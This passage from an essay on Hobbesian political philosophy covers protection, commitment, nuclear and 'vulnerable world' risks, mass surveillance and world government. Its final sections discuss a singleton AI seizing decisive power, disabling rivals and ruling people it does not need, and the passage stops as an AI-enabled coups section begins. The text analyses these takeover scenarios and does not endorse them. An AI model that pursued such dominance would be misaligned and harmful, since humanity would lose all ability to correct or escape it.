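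Many historians think these figures are too high. Rummel collected published estimates of very uneven quality and chose a middle value between the high and low ones, so a few wild guesses could raise the result. Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia in *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004) and found that unreliable sources had inflated them. The difference is even larger for the Soviet Union. Rummel attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule. The historian Timothy Snyder, writing in 2011 after the Soviet archives had opened, estimated 6 million deliberate killings of civilians, or 9 million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included.

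Even if Rummel's original total were three times too high, it would still exceed his figure for deaths in combat. The danger Locke compared to a lion is therefore real. But Rummel's totals include foreigners, so they do not show that every victim was killed by a supposed protector. Most of the people Nazi Germany murdered were citizens of countries it had invaded. A Hobbesian could also point out that Stalin's party and Mao's both came to power through civil war.

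Turner suggests that, since 2001, terrorists may now threaten freedom more than governments do. He cites an increase in terrorist incidents in Europe from 253 in 2016 to 282 in 2017. But the number of incidents does not measure how many people died, and no terrorist group has killed nearly as many people as the worst governments have. If terrorism is now the greater danger in stable democracies, one reason may be that their governments have to obey the law.

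### Holding a ruler to a promise

*The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast, 1995) describes the commitment problem as a dilemma in which a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. It argues that thriving markets need institutions that make the state's promise to respect people's rights believable, and it credits federalism with doing this in England and the United States.

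The difficulty is explaining how an institution could restrain someone who commands the army. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. Suppose a general who rules five towns takes the poorest one's harvest. He can burn that town if it alone stops paying taxes, but he cannot feed his soldiers if all five stop. Each town would be willing to resist if the others did, but none wants to go first.

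A published rule can help because it lets everyone see when the general breaks it. If all the towns know that he may take no more than a tenth of any harvest, each can expect the others to react when he takes more. He then has a reason to keep within the limit, because he would lose his revenue by breaking it. Weingast called such a limit self-enforcing, but he also saw that towns often fail to defend one because the general can share the stolen harvest with the richest town, which then gains by staying quiet. Olson was even more pessimistic about large populations, arguing that people who would all benefit from overthrowing a tyrant may still leave the risk to someone else.

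Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. A clerk told by the general to list people to arrest may want to refuse, but refusing is dangerous if every other clerk obeys. A widely known law against such arrests can lead each clerk to expect that the others will refuse too. The law can therefore restrain a ruler who needs clerks, even if there is no police force above him.

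### The English Crown after 1688

The best-known historical case is England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers. Charles I forced people to lend him money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of more than £1 million, most of it owed to London's bankers. Lenders could not easily sue a king who could dismiss the judges.

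Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable by limiting its powers. Parliament took control of taxation and gained a regular say in government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders, who were well represented in Parliament, could now expect repayment, so the government could borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. Interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 5% in the early 1720s.

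Later research has weakened this account. Gregory Clark (1996) looked at returns on land and other private property from 1540 to 1800 and found no improvement around 1688, which suggests that most owners had not greatly feared confiscation before the revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and moved mostly with wars. David Stasavage (2007) linked cheaper borrowing to periods when the Whig party was in control, since many of the government's creditors supported the party.

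War also explains part of the increase in debt. Tilly cites the economic historian Earl Hamilton, who found that England's national debt effectively began in 1689 and grew mainly during major wars. Even so, the new institutions probably helped to make the Crown's promises believable, but slowly, and only because people who wanted repayment had enough political power to insist on it. The institutions did much less for people who had no vote or seat in Parliament. Tilly notes that the property rights European states protected in this period were mainly those of capital.

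England is also an awkward example of how to limit a ruler with no rivals, because Olson attributed the settlement there to a stalemate. After decades of conflict, no leader or group was strong enough to impose its will on all the others, so each preferred a Parliament that included its rivals, an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights. Under Olson's theory, any of them that could have become a new absolute ruler would have done so.

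### A protector who never uses his power

The general might rule for thirty years without taking a single apple beyond the tax he had announced. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that such a ruler would still deprive people of their freedom. He compared the ruler's subjects to a slave whose kind master never beats him or stops him from going where he likes, but could do either tomorrow. Pettit called this domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it.

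Domination affects how people live. Farmers who depend on the general's goodwill will probably laugh at his jokes and soften their complaints about his officers. Pettit wanted the people to share control over the government's power rather than weaken the government, because a government too weak to stop bullies would leave people under the bullies' domination. A bailiff who may enter a house only with a warrant, which the owner can challenge in court, interferes with the owner without dominating her.

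One reply is that freedom from domination may be worth less than safety. Suppose a kind general rules a valley with one killing a year, and an elected council that answers to the law governs a similar valley with twenty. Many parents would choose to live under the general. This would be reasonable if they knew the numbers would stay the same, but restraint in his valley depends on his character and later on his successor's. Even after thirty good years under the general, parents would know almost nothing about how his son would rule.

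Matthew Kramer raised a different objection in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), using the example of a gentle giant who could easily subdue his neighbours but prefers to live alone in the hills. If the giant is extremely unlikely ever to bother anyone, Kramer thought, his neighbours are hardly less free because of him. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit's standard cannot be met, because enough people acting together could always overpower any one person. For example, four of the five towns could crush the fifth even if the general had never arrived.

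Kramer's objection is convincing about safety, which depends on how likely the giant is to attack. But Pettit was describing a separate loss. A farmer who knew the general would never harm her would be safe, but she would still live as she pleased only because he allowed it.

### Whether limits weaken a protector

Britain's experience in the Napoleonic Wars is evidence against Hobbes's expectation that limits on a ruler's power would leave him short of money and unable to defend his people. According to Tilly, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the wars, almost three times the French level, although Britain had a strong Parliament and Napoleon was close to an absolute ruler. Tilly gives other reasons for Britain's advantage, including its smaller spending on land forces and its reliance on taxes on trade, which were cheaper to collect. Olson cites an estimate that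 democracies have been about twice as likely as dictatorships to win their wars, but democracies may choose their wars more carefully.

Some limits weaken a protector badly. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could veto the work of an entire session of parliament. Deputies used this power often, sometimes with foreign encouragement, and the country failed to build an army that could match its neighbours'. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves. The veto could stop the state from raising troops at all, whereas England's limits mostly governed who had to agree to taxes and how the king could spend the money.

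Limits can also allow for emergencies. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, whose work Turner discusses, proposed letting a government detain terrorism suspects on reasonable suspicion for a short time after an attack. The powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them every two months, first by a bare majority, then by 60%, 70% and finally 80%. A government could act immediately but would find the emergency increasingly hard to extend.

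The tax-or-seize example shows that a good limit penalises a ruler for betraying his subjects without making honest rule much riskier. The ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 gains 100 by seizing everything, so he will protect the towns if they can make him expect to lose more than 100 for robbing them. But if they do this by keeping an army that might also overthrow a ruler who had kept his word, the general with a discount factor of 0.9 would be less sure of his future. If his discount factor fell to 0.85, his taxes would be worth only 200, and he would gain by robbing towns he had previously been willing to protect.

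Limits of this kind usually do more to make a protector's promise believable than to weaken the protector, provided it can still raise troops and act quickly. But a dominant controller cannot easily adopt them. The general could publish a charter, but if he could ignore it without consequence, the farmers would learn only what he wanted them to believe about his intentions. To bind himself, he would have to leave the towns with some power he could not take back, such as control over his soldiers' pay, and he would then no longer be a ruler nobody could resist.

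## Whether states can protect against widely available means of destruction

A ruler who has every reason to keep his promise of protection may still be unable to do so. When an enemy grew stronger, governments used to raise more troops or build thicker walls. The political scientist John Herz argued in 1957 that neither would help against nuclear weapons, and that states could no longer protect the people inside their borders.

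### From castles to hydrogen bombs

Herz's *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* started from a claim close to Hobbes's, that in the long run people accept the authority of whoever can protect them. Herz used it to explain why kingdoms replaced castles. A baron could shelter nearby villagers behind his walls until cannon could knock the walls down. Kings then offered protection on a larger scale, with fortresses along the frontier and a peaceful country behind them. Herz called this outer defence a hard shell.

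He thought several developments had weakened the state's ability to protect its people. Blockades could starve a country without an invasion, propaganda could turn its citizens against their government, and bombers could fly over its fortresses. Nuclear weapons removed what protection remained, because an enemy could now destroy a country without first defeating its army. If people obey whoever can protect them, this also put the state's claim to obedience in doubt.

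Herz partly retracted this in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). States had multiplied as colonies became independent, and many of their citizens felt intensely loyal to them. Nuclear weapons had proved so destructive that their owners hardly dared to use them. These were good reasons to expect states to survive, but they did not show that a government could stop a nuclear missile.

Deterrence works by threatening revenge. Suppose the general cannot stop a neighbouring army from burning all five towns, but could burn the neighbour's towns in return. His people may be safe for decades, but their safety depends on what the neighbour wants and believes. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and experts disagree about how much of this was luck. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites one estimate, based on a list of near misses, that the United States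 and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. It also cites scholars who think the risk was always very low.

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, developed Herz's point in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that the area a government must cover to keep people safe depends on how quickly others can destroy them and from how far away. A kingdom was large enough when the worst weapon was a cannon, but missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour, so states with no common restraints are now dangerously close to Hobbes's state of nature. Deudney also saw a danger inside nuclear states. A president with a few minutes to answer an attack cannot consult a legislature, so even a republic leaves the decision to one person. He favoured mutual restraints on weapons over a world state.

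### Bostrom's vulnerable world

So far, deterrence has had to work on only a few governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if making a bomb had been easy. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

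In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade many other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he convinced the American government to close its physics departments, the dismissed students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with many cities in ruins, no electricity, police raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for anyone with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

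Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

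This condition has three features. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

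He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

Bostrom distinguished four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
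|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | Easy nukes | Stopping attackers before they act |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain by using devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | An authority that can restrain states |
| 2b | Very many people gain by doing a little damage each | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Rules that every state enforces |
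| 0 | An invention that seemed worth the risk turns out to be catastrophic | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution before anyone tries it |

Type 0 is less far-fetched than it may sound, because scientists have made serious mistakes about dangerous experiments. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. In the 1940s, other scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire, and fortunately they were right.

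A Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a germ able to kill billions in that year, Bostrom thought civilisation would probably last only a few years. He left open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

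### Why punishment would not be enough

In the game between the farmers Ines and Tomas, a fine stops raids when raiders expect to lose more than they gain. A court can take nothing from a person who plans to die in an explosion he sets off, so he might not be deterred even if he were certain to be identified. Such people exist. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

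Protecting against them requires stopping attacks before they happen. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people today. The table shows what would happen if each of these people tried once to destroy a city and the police had the same independent chance of stopping each attempt.

| Share of attempts the police stop | Cities they can expect to lose | Chance of losing none |
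|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

A police force that stopped 99% of murders would be exceptionally good, but the same success rate here would still leave 80 cities destroyed. Whether 99.99% is good enough depends on the weapon. Civilisation could survive the loss of a city or two, but if each attack released a germ that could kill billions, a force that stopped 99.99% of them would still leave a 55% chance of catastrophe. Even the best force in the table offers only a probabilistic guarantee, and its strength depends on a guess about how many attackers there are.

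### The freedom tag

Bostrom sketched a system that might intercept attacks this reliably and called it the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a device around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers.

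He calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person a year. He offered this price as an example rather than a forecast, and thought savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it.

False alarms would be another problem. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would send the officers eight million innocent people along with the 8,000 plotters. Bostrom also mentioned a cruder policy of locking up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, which could imprison up to 99 innocent people for every real plotter. He expected strong public support for roughly that ratio after a few great cities had been destroyed.

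Governments might not be able to wait for such a warning before building the surveillance system. A blogger could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction within days of a laboratory discovering it, but the system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considered building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

He admitted that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. Even under a decent government, people who knew that everything was recorded might become more cautious and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

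To reduce these risks, Bostrom suggested a system that would work only with the permission of several independent bodies, so that no ruler could use it alone. But if every body had to agree, any one of them could block a search that would have saved a city, much as a single deputy could stop Poland from raising troops. He concluded only that the danger is one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that other considerations might outweigh it.

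### A world government on Hobbes's principles

Watching citizens does not stop states from attacking each other, and may make them better at war. A country that refused to watch its citizens could also become a base for people who threatened everyone else. Bostrom therefore thought that some vulnerabilities would require an authority over states. He wrote that one superpower strong enough to impose its will on the others would be sufficient for this purpose. That superpower would be a dominant controller on a world scale.

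*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) uses Hobbes's theory to defend a world government. Hobbes valued the state for what it does for individuals, so on Sætra's reading national borders have no value of their own. If people would be safer under one government than under nearly two hundred, they have the same reason to create it that Hobbes's individuals had to create a state.

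Sætra uses two cases to show the limits of the present system. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other countries sent money and equipment but would not fight. Governments have also failed to do enough about climate change, although the UN's climate panel considers the necessary measures technically and economically possible. He calls his argument Hobbesian but "no longer Hobbes' own".

Hobbes did not recommend a world government. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but thought that their hostility caused less misery than a state of nature among individuals, because kings protected "the industry of their subjects". David Gauthier observed in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons bring states closer to the equal vulnerability of Hobbes's individuals. A nuclear war could kill those subjects and destroy their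 work, so Hobbes's reason for tolerating hostility between states no longer applies.

Sætra's extension of Hobbes is therefore strongest for nuclear war, and weaker for his own two cases. A world government able to stop Russia would first have had to take away its nuclear weapons, and fear of those weapons was a large part of why nobody else would fight. On the environment, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though no higher power could force them to. Replacing those chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, but the treaty shows that some global problems can be solved without a global sovereign.

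Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states with no common law are in a condition of war, but in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred even this to rule by a single power that had absorbed the other states. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Its subjects would lose their freedom, and later the security they had traded it for. Kant proposed instead a federation of republics that could not coerce its members. Sætra notes that critics think this would differ little from the present system.

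Kant wrote when an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila. Instant communication and cheap cameras would help a distant government enforce its laws, which makes the collapse he predicted less likely but also makes the despotism easier to maintain.

### Torres's case for a superintelligent protector

The philosopher Émile Torres doubted that more surveillance, which some scholars had proposed as a response to the spread of destructive power, could protect states. In *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance* (2018), Torres argued that new technologies with both peaceful and violent uses are giving small groups the kind of destructive power that only states used to have, while also weakening governments' ability to enforce the law.

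Suppose any angry household in the valley could kill the general's inspectors with a cheap drone, and nobody could tell who had sent it. The general could order everyone to wear a freedom tag, but soon nobody would be willing to check the tags. He could then no longer provide the protection for which the towns obey him.

Torres concluded that, as things looked in 2018, the only plausible escape was a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence, meaning one that reliably promotes human well-being. People would enter a new social contract under its protection.

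Torres reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, so it holds only if small groups gain destructive power faster than the police gain ways to stop them. It also depends on someone being able to build a friendly superintelligence before that gap becomes fatal. The failure of states would not show that a better protector exists.

### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

Torres's argument depends on small groups becoming able to do more and more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted this trend, writing that he had yet to see a data series that showed it for guns, germs, hacking or any similar means. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the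 damage done by small actors. Sandberg reported that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar by one index, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

Kelly's claim is too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. Killing that many people would have been very hard for one person in Roman times, but it is still far from destroying a city. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. In the 1990s, at least, intent and money were not enough to kill huge numbers of people.

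The lack of a trend is decent evidence that lone attackers had not become steadily more dangerous by 2018. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility of a black ball, because a single discovery like Szilard's in the easy nukes case could come without any earlier rise in deaths.

Hanson also warned against basing policy on extreme cases, since people can imagine disasters caused by too much government as well as by too little. He objected that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of stronger governance without looking for new dangers.

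### Whether inventions could protect people instead

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that new technologies can protect people from each other's dangers. Cheap vaccines and better masks could protect against an engineered germ, and stronger buildings or more scattered towns could reduce the harm from a bomb. He imagines an urn that holds only two balls, a black one for a dangerous technology and another for its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black one comes first half the time. If they draw both together, they never face the danger without the antidote. He concludes that faster and broader research can make the world safer.

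This conclusion depends on his assumption that every danger has an antidote. Bostrom thought there might never be a technology that protects against nuclear weapons. An antidote must also reach people in time. A germ could spread around the world in weeks, while factories might need many months to make billions of doses of a vaccine.

Tabarrok's argument about the protector's motives is stronger. He points out that a world surveillance state would want powerful weapons to prevent regions from breaking away, and powerful AI to watch everyone. It might also suppress harmless inventions that could make other groups rich enough to challenge it. Existing states subsidise fossil fuels despite the damage they cause, so a state that can solve a problem may still choose not to. In a later comment, Tabarrok conceded that he had carelessly described Bostrom's plan as a cure for everything, but he still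 thought Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

### Whether surveillance would create more attackers

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression helps to create the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. Strict surveillance could therefore add to the threat it is meant to contain.

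Suppose a new surveillance system raises the share of attacks the police stop from 99.9% to 99.95%, but makes so many people desperate that the number of attackers triples from 8,000 to 24,000. The expected number of cities destroyed rises from 8 to 12, even though the police miss half as large a share of attacks. But Ćirković's main illustration is a novel, and he gives no data on how many real attackers oppression has produced.

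He recommends adding two measures to Bostrom's proposals: programmes to deradicalise potential attackers, and a map of possible technologies that would help people avoid the dangerous ones. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of attackers might cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one attacker or a million to devastate civilisation. If each tenfold range between those numbers is equally likely, halving the number of attackers makes a difference in only about one case in twenty. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would increase the risk by only about as much, so Ćirković's effect matters most for a weapon like the city bomb, where each extra attacker threatens another city.

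### A world tyranny that lasts

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He acknowledged that this involved guesswork. Quoting the estimate on Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global dangers would end in totalitarianism.

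The main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last long. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that Hitler ruled for less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. But those regimes had rivals, and the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* credits the West's example with an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Under a world government, nobody could see people living better in another country. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan also thought that better surveillance or much longer lives for leaders could make such a regime more stable. A regime whose ruler lived for centuries would rarely face a succession. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that reduce global risks, considers the danger much lower than 5%.

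Caplan urged people who want countries to unite against global threats to consider the possibility that "unification itself is the greater threat". The answer depends on how much unification would change each risk. Suppose that over a century it cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 6%, but raised the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 1% to 4%. Unification would prevent more disasters than it caused, but it could still do more harm than good, because survivors might recover from a catastrophe that killed 15% of humanity, while the tyranny could last for a thousand years.

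States can take some protective measures without any of them ruling the rest. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine to make it, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could help, and cites existing limits on nuclear weapons. But such measures work only against dangers that people have already recognised and that depend on something governments can control, so they would do very little against a bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

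## What changes when the protector is a singleton AI

Some dangers, such as a bomb that anyone could make, would defeat any state that faced them alone. A singleton could act against them everywhere at once, but its subjects would have nowhere to go if it failed them. If the singleton were an AI system, or a few people who commanded one, it might not even need its subjects' work or taxes.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton, and his warning

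Bostrom argued that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He thought some of these problems might be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers.

Arms races are the most familiar example. Two countries may each spend a tenth of their income on weapons because the other does, and be no safer than if neither had spent anything. Bostrom also feared a race to settle space. The economist Robin Hanson had developed a model in which competing colonists burn up the resources they reach, because rivals overtake anyone who stops to use them carefully.

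The other two problems on his list are less obvious. One state or person might acquire a decisive technology and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. The winner might then become a singleton, but a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Competition might also slowly reward the wrong way of life. If workers who never rest or play music always outcompete those who do, rest and music may eventually disappear. A singleton could change what competition rewards.

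A singleton could be a government, a machine, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it could take over the world. It could also form without a ruler, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code, everyone else would have good reason to adopt it. Such a code might end an arms race with nobody in command, so not all the advantages Bostrom listed require a dominant controller.

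Bostrom's main warning was that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, as roughly three million East Germans did before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. None of this would help people under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggested that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but they would survive only as long as it allowed them to.

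He also thought that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable. He thought one would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands of hunters into nations and international bodies. That trend is fairly weak evidence, since the number of independent states has also grown, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 today.

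### How one AI project could outgrow the rest

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how some experts expect a singleton to arise. In this view, called the dominance doctrine, AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The leading project pulls further ahead, and its systems design weapons and defences that can disable every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The winner then shuts down all other AI programmes.

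A project's relative lead grows only if it improves at a faster rate than its rival. Suppose two projects each double their capability every three months, and one is six months ahead. The leader is four times as capable as its rival, and stays that way while both keep up this pace. But if better AI speeds up research, the leader might double its capability every two months while its rival still needs three. After a year, the leader would be sixteen times as capable as its rival. Even then, it could dominate the world only if it could stop every missile submarine from retaliating.

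Amadori and colleagues contrast this view with two others. Some experts expect equally fast progress but think the winners would lose control of their system, in which case the singleton would be the AI itself rather than a group of people. Others expect AI to replace many workers without giving anyone the power to overcome every rival, so there would be no singleton.

### When no coalition could threaten the ruler

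Hobbes's argument starts from the rough equality of people, but a singleton AI would have no equal. It would not sleep, could run in many places at once and could, by definition, defeat any group that tried to overthrow it. Its subjects would still need protection from one another, because they would still be roughly equal and two families could still feud over a field. But the AI would not need to make peace for its own safety, as even the strongest person does in the state of nature, where someone might kill him at night.

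David Hume thought justice depends on some equality of power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought people ought to treat these creatures gently, but would not owe them justice. Under a singleton AI, people would be in the creatures' position. Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion because infants seem to have rights against adults they cannot resist, but an infant's safety still depends on how much those adults care about it.

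Subjects would also lose the power to make a ruler keep his promises by withholding taxes together. If the general's army consists of machines that need no food or pay, all five towns can stop paying taxes at the same time and still have no leverage over him.

### When the ruler needs no soldiers or taxpayers

At a discount factor of 0.9, the general protected his towns because their taxes were worth 300 to him, while seizing everything was worth only 250. Suppose machines do most of the valley's work, and the townspeople can pay only 5 a year instead of 30. Their taxes are then worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, so he does much better by seizing everything.

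The ruler would prefer to keep taxing the people only if his discount factor were above 0.98. Few human rulers could be that patient and that sure of keeping power, but a singleton AI might be, since it would not age or face a coup. At 0.99, the same taxes would be worth 500 to it. A very patient ruler might therefore protect people who contributed very little.

But this result depends on the ruler getting nothing after the seizure. That assumption made sense when the land was worthless without farmers. If machines could farm it and earn the ruler 20 a year, starting the year after the seizure, a more patient ruler would find seizing the land more attractive.

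| Discount factor | Tax of 5 a year for ever | Seize everything, earn nothing afterwards | Seize everything, then earn 20 a year from machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 250 | 430 |
| 0.98 | 250 | 250 | 1,230 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 250 | 2,230 |

These sums depend on the ruler wanting wealth. A singleton with factories all over the planet might not bother to take 250 from five towns, but it would also have no selfish reason to put out a fire in one of them. The people there would be safe only if it cared about them, or if someone had designed it to act as though it did.

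### When there is no other protector

Hobbes's rule that the duty to obey ends when protection fails is useful because it frees people to find another protector. A singleton's subjects might correctly conclude that they no longer owed it obedience, but they would have no other protector to turn to. On the stricter reading of *Leviathan*, they would owe it obedience even if it neglected them, because it would still have the power to protect them.

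A singleton could also fail without neglecting anyone. Suppose one has kept the peace for a century when a solar storm destroys its computers. A town whose police force collapses can normally borrow officers from the next town, but here every town loses its protector at once, and hardly anyone alive has ever investigated a murder. For some years, at least, people might be less safe than if they had never had a singleton.

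### Hobbes on irresistible power

Hobbes did discuss one ruler whom nobody could resist or escape, namely God. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he argued that God's right to rule comes from "irresistible power" rather than from a covenant or from gratitude for having created people. In his account, everyone naturally had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People gave up that right because they could not enforce it and trying was dangerous. Hobbes thought that even a human being with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended everyone "according to his own discretion".

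A singleton AI would come closer to having irresistible power than any king has. On Hobbes's argument, it would have a right to rule even if no one had promised to obey it, and even a right to hurt people who had done nothing wrong. His example was Job, an innocent man whom God made suffer. When Job complained, God answered by asking where Job had been when God laid the foundations of the earth.

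The argument does not show that anyone has a duty to obey. If the AI has a natural right to rule Marta, the baker from the militia's town, it does no wrong by ruling her, but she may also do no wrong by resisting. Hobbes likewise allows a condemned prisoner to resist his guard. Marta has also done nothing that would oblige her to obey under his theory. In *De Cive* (1642), he traced the obligation to obey God to human weakness, arguing that people who despair of resisting cannot help giving way. But someone who gives way because she has lost hope is only submitting, and she might stop as soon as she saw a chance of success.

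Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected every argument from strength in *The Social Contract* (1762). Giving way to force is necessary or at best prudent, he wrote, and a right that comes from strength disappears when the strength does. He granted that all power comes from God, but said that illness does too, and nobody thinks it wrong to call a doctor. Believers can reply that they owe God obedience because he is good. Hobbes rejected goodness as the basis for God's right to rule, so his argument gives no such reason to obey an AI.

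Hobbes also counted as God's subjects only people who believe that God governs the world and has given them commands. He considered atheists God's enemies, who can shake off "their ease, but not their yoke". Similarly, someone who refused to recognise the AI's rule would owe it nothing but would still be in its power.

Jones explains in *The Natural Kingdom of God in Hobbes's Political Thought* that Hobbes was mainly worried about clergy who claimed authority over the king because their church was God's kingdom. Hobbes answered that God's kingdom now existed on earth only in the form of ordinary commonwealths. A singleton AI could create a similar danger if its orders reached the public only through its engineers. They would be claiming to speak for a power greater than the state, and nobody else could tell the system's orders from theirs.

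### People who rule through AI

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if a leader no longer needed such officers.

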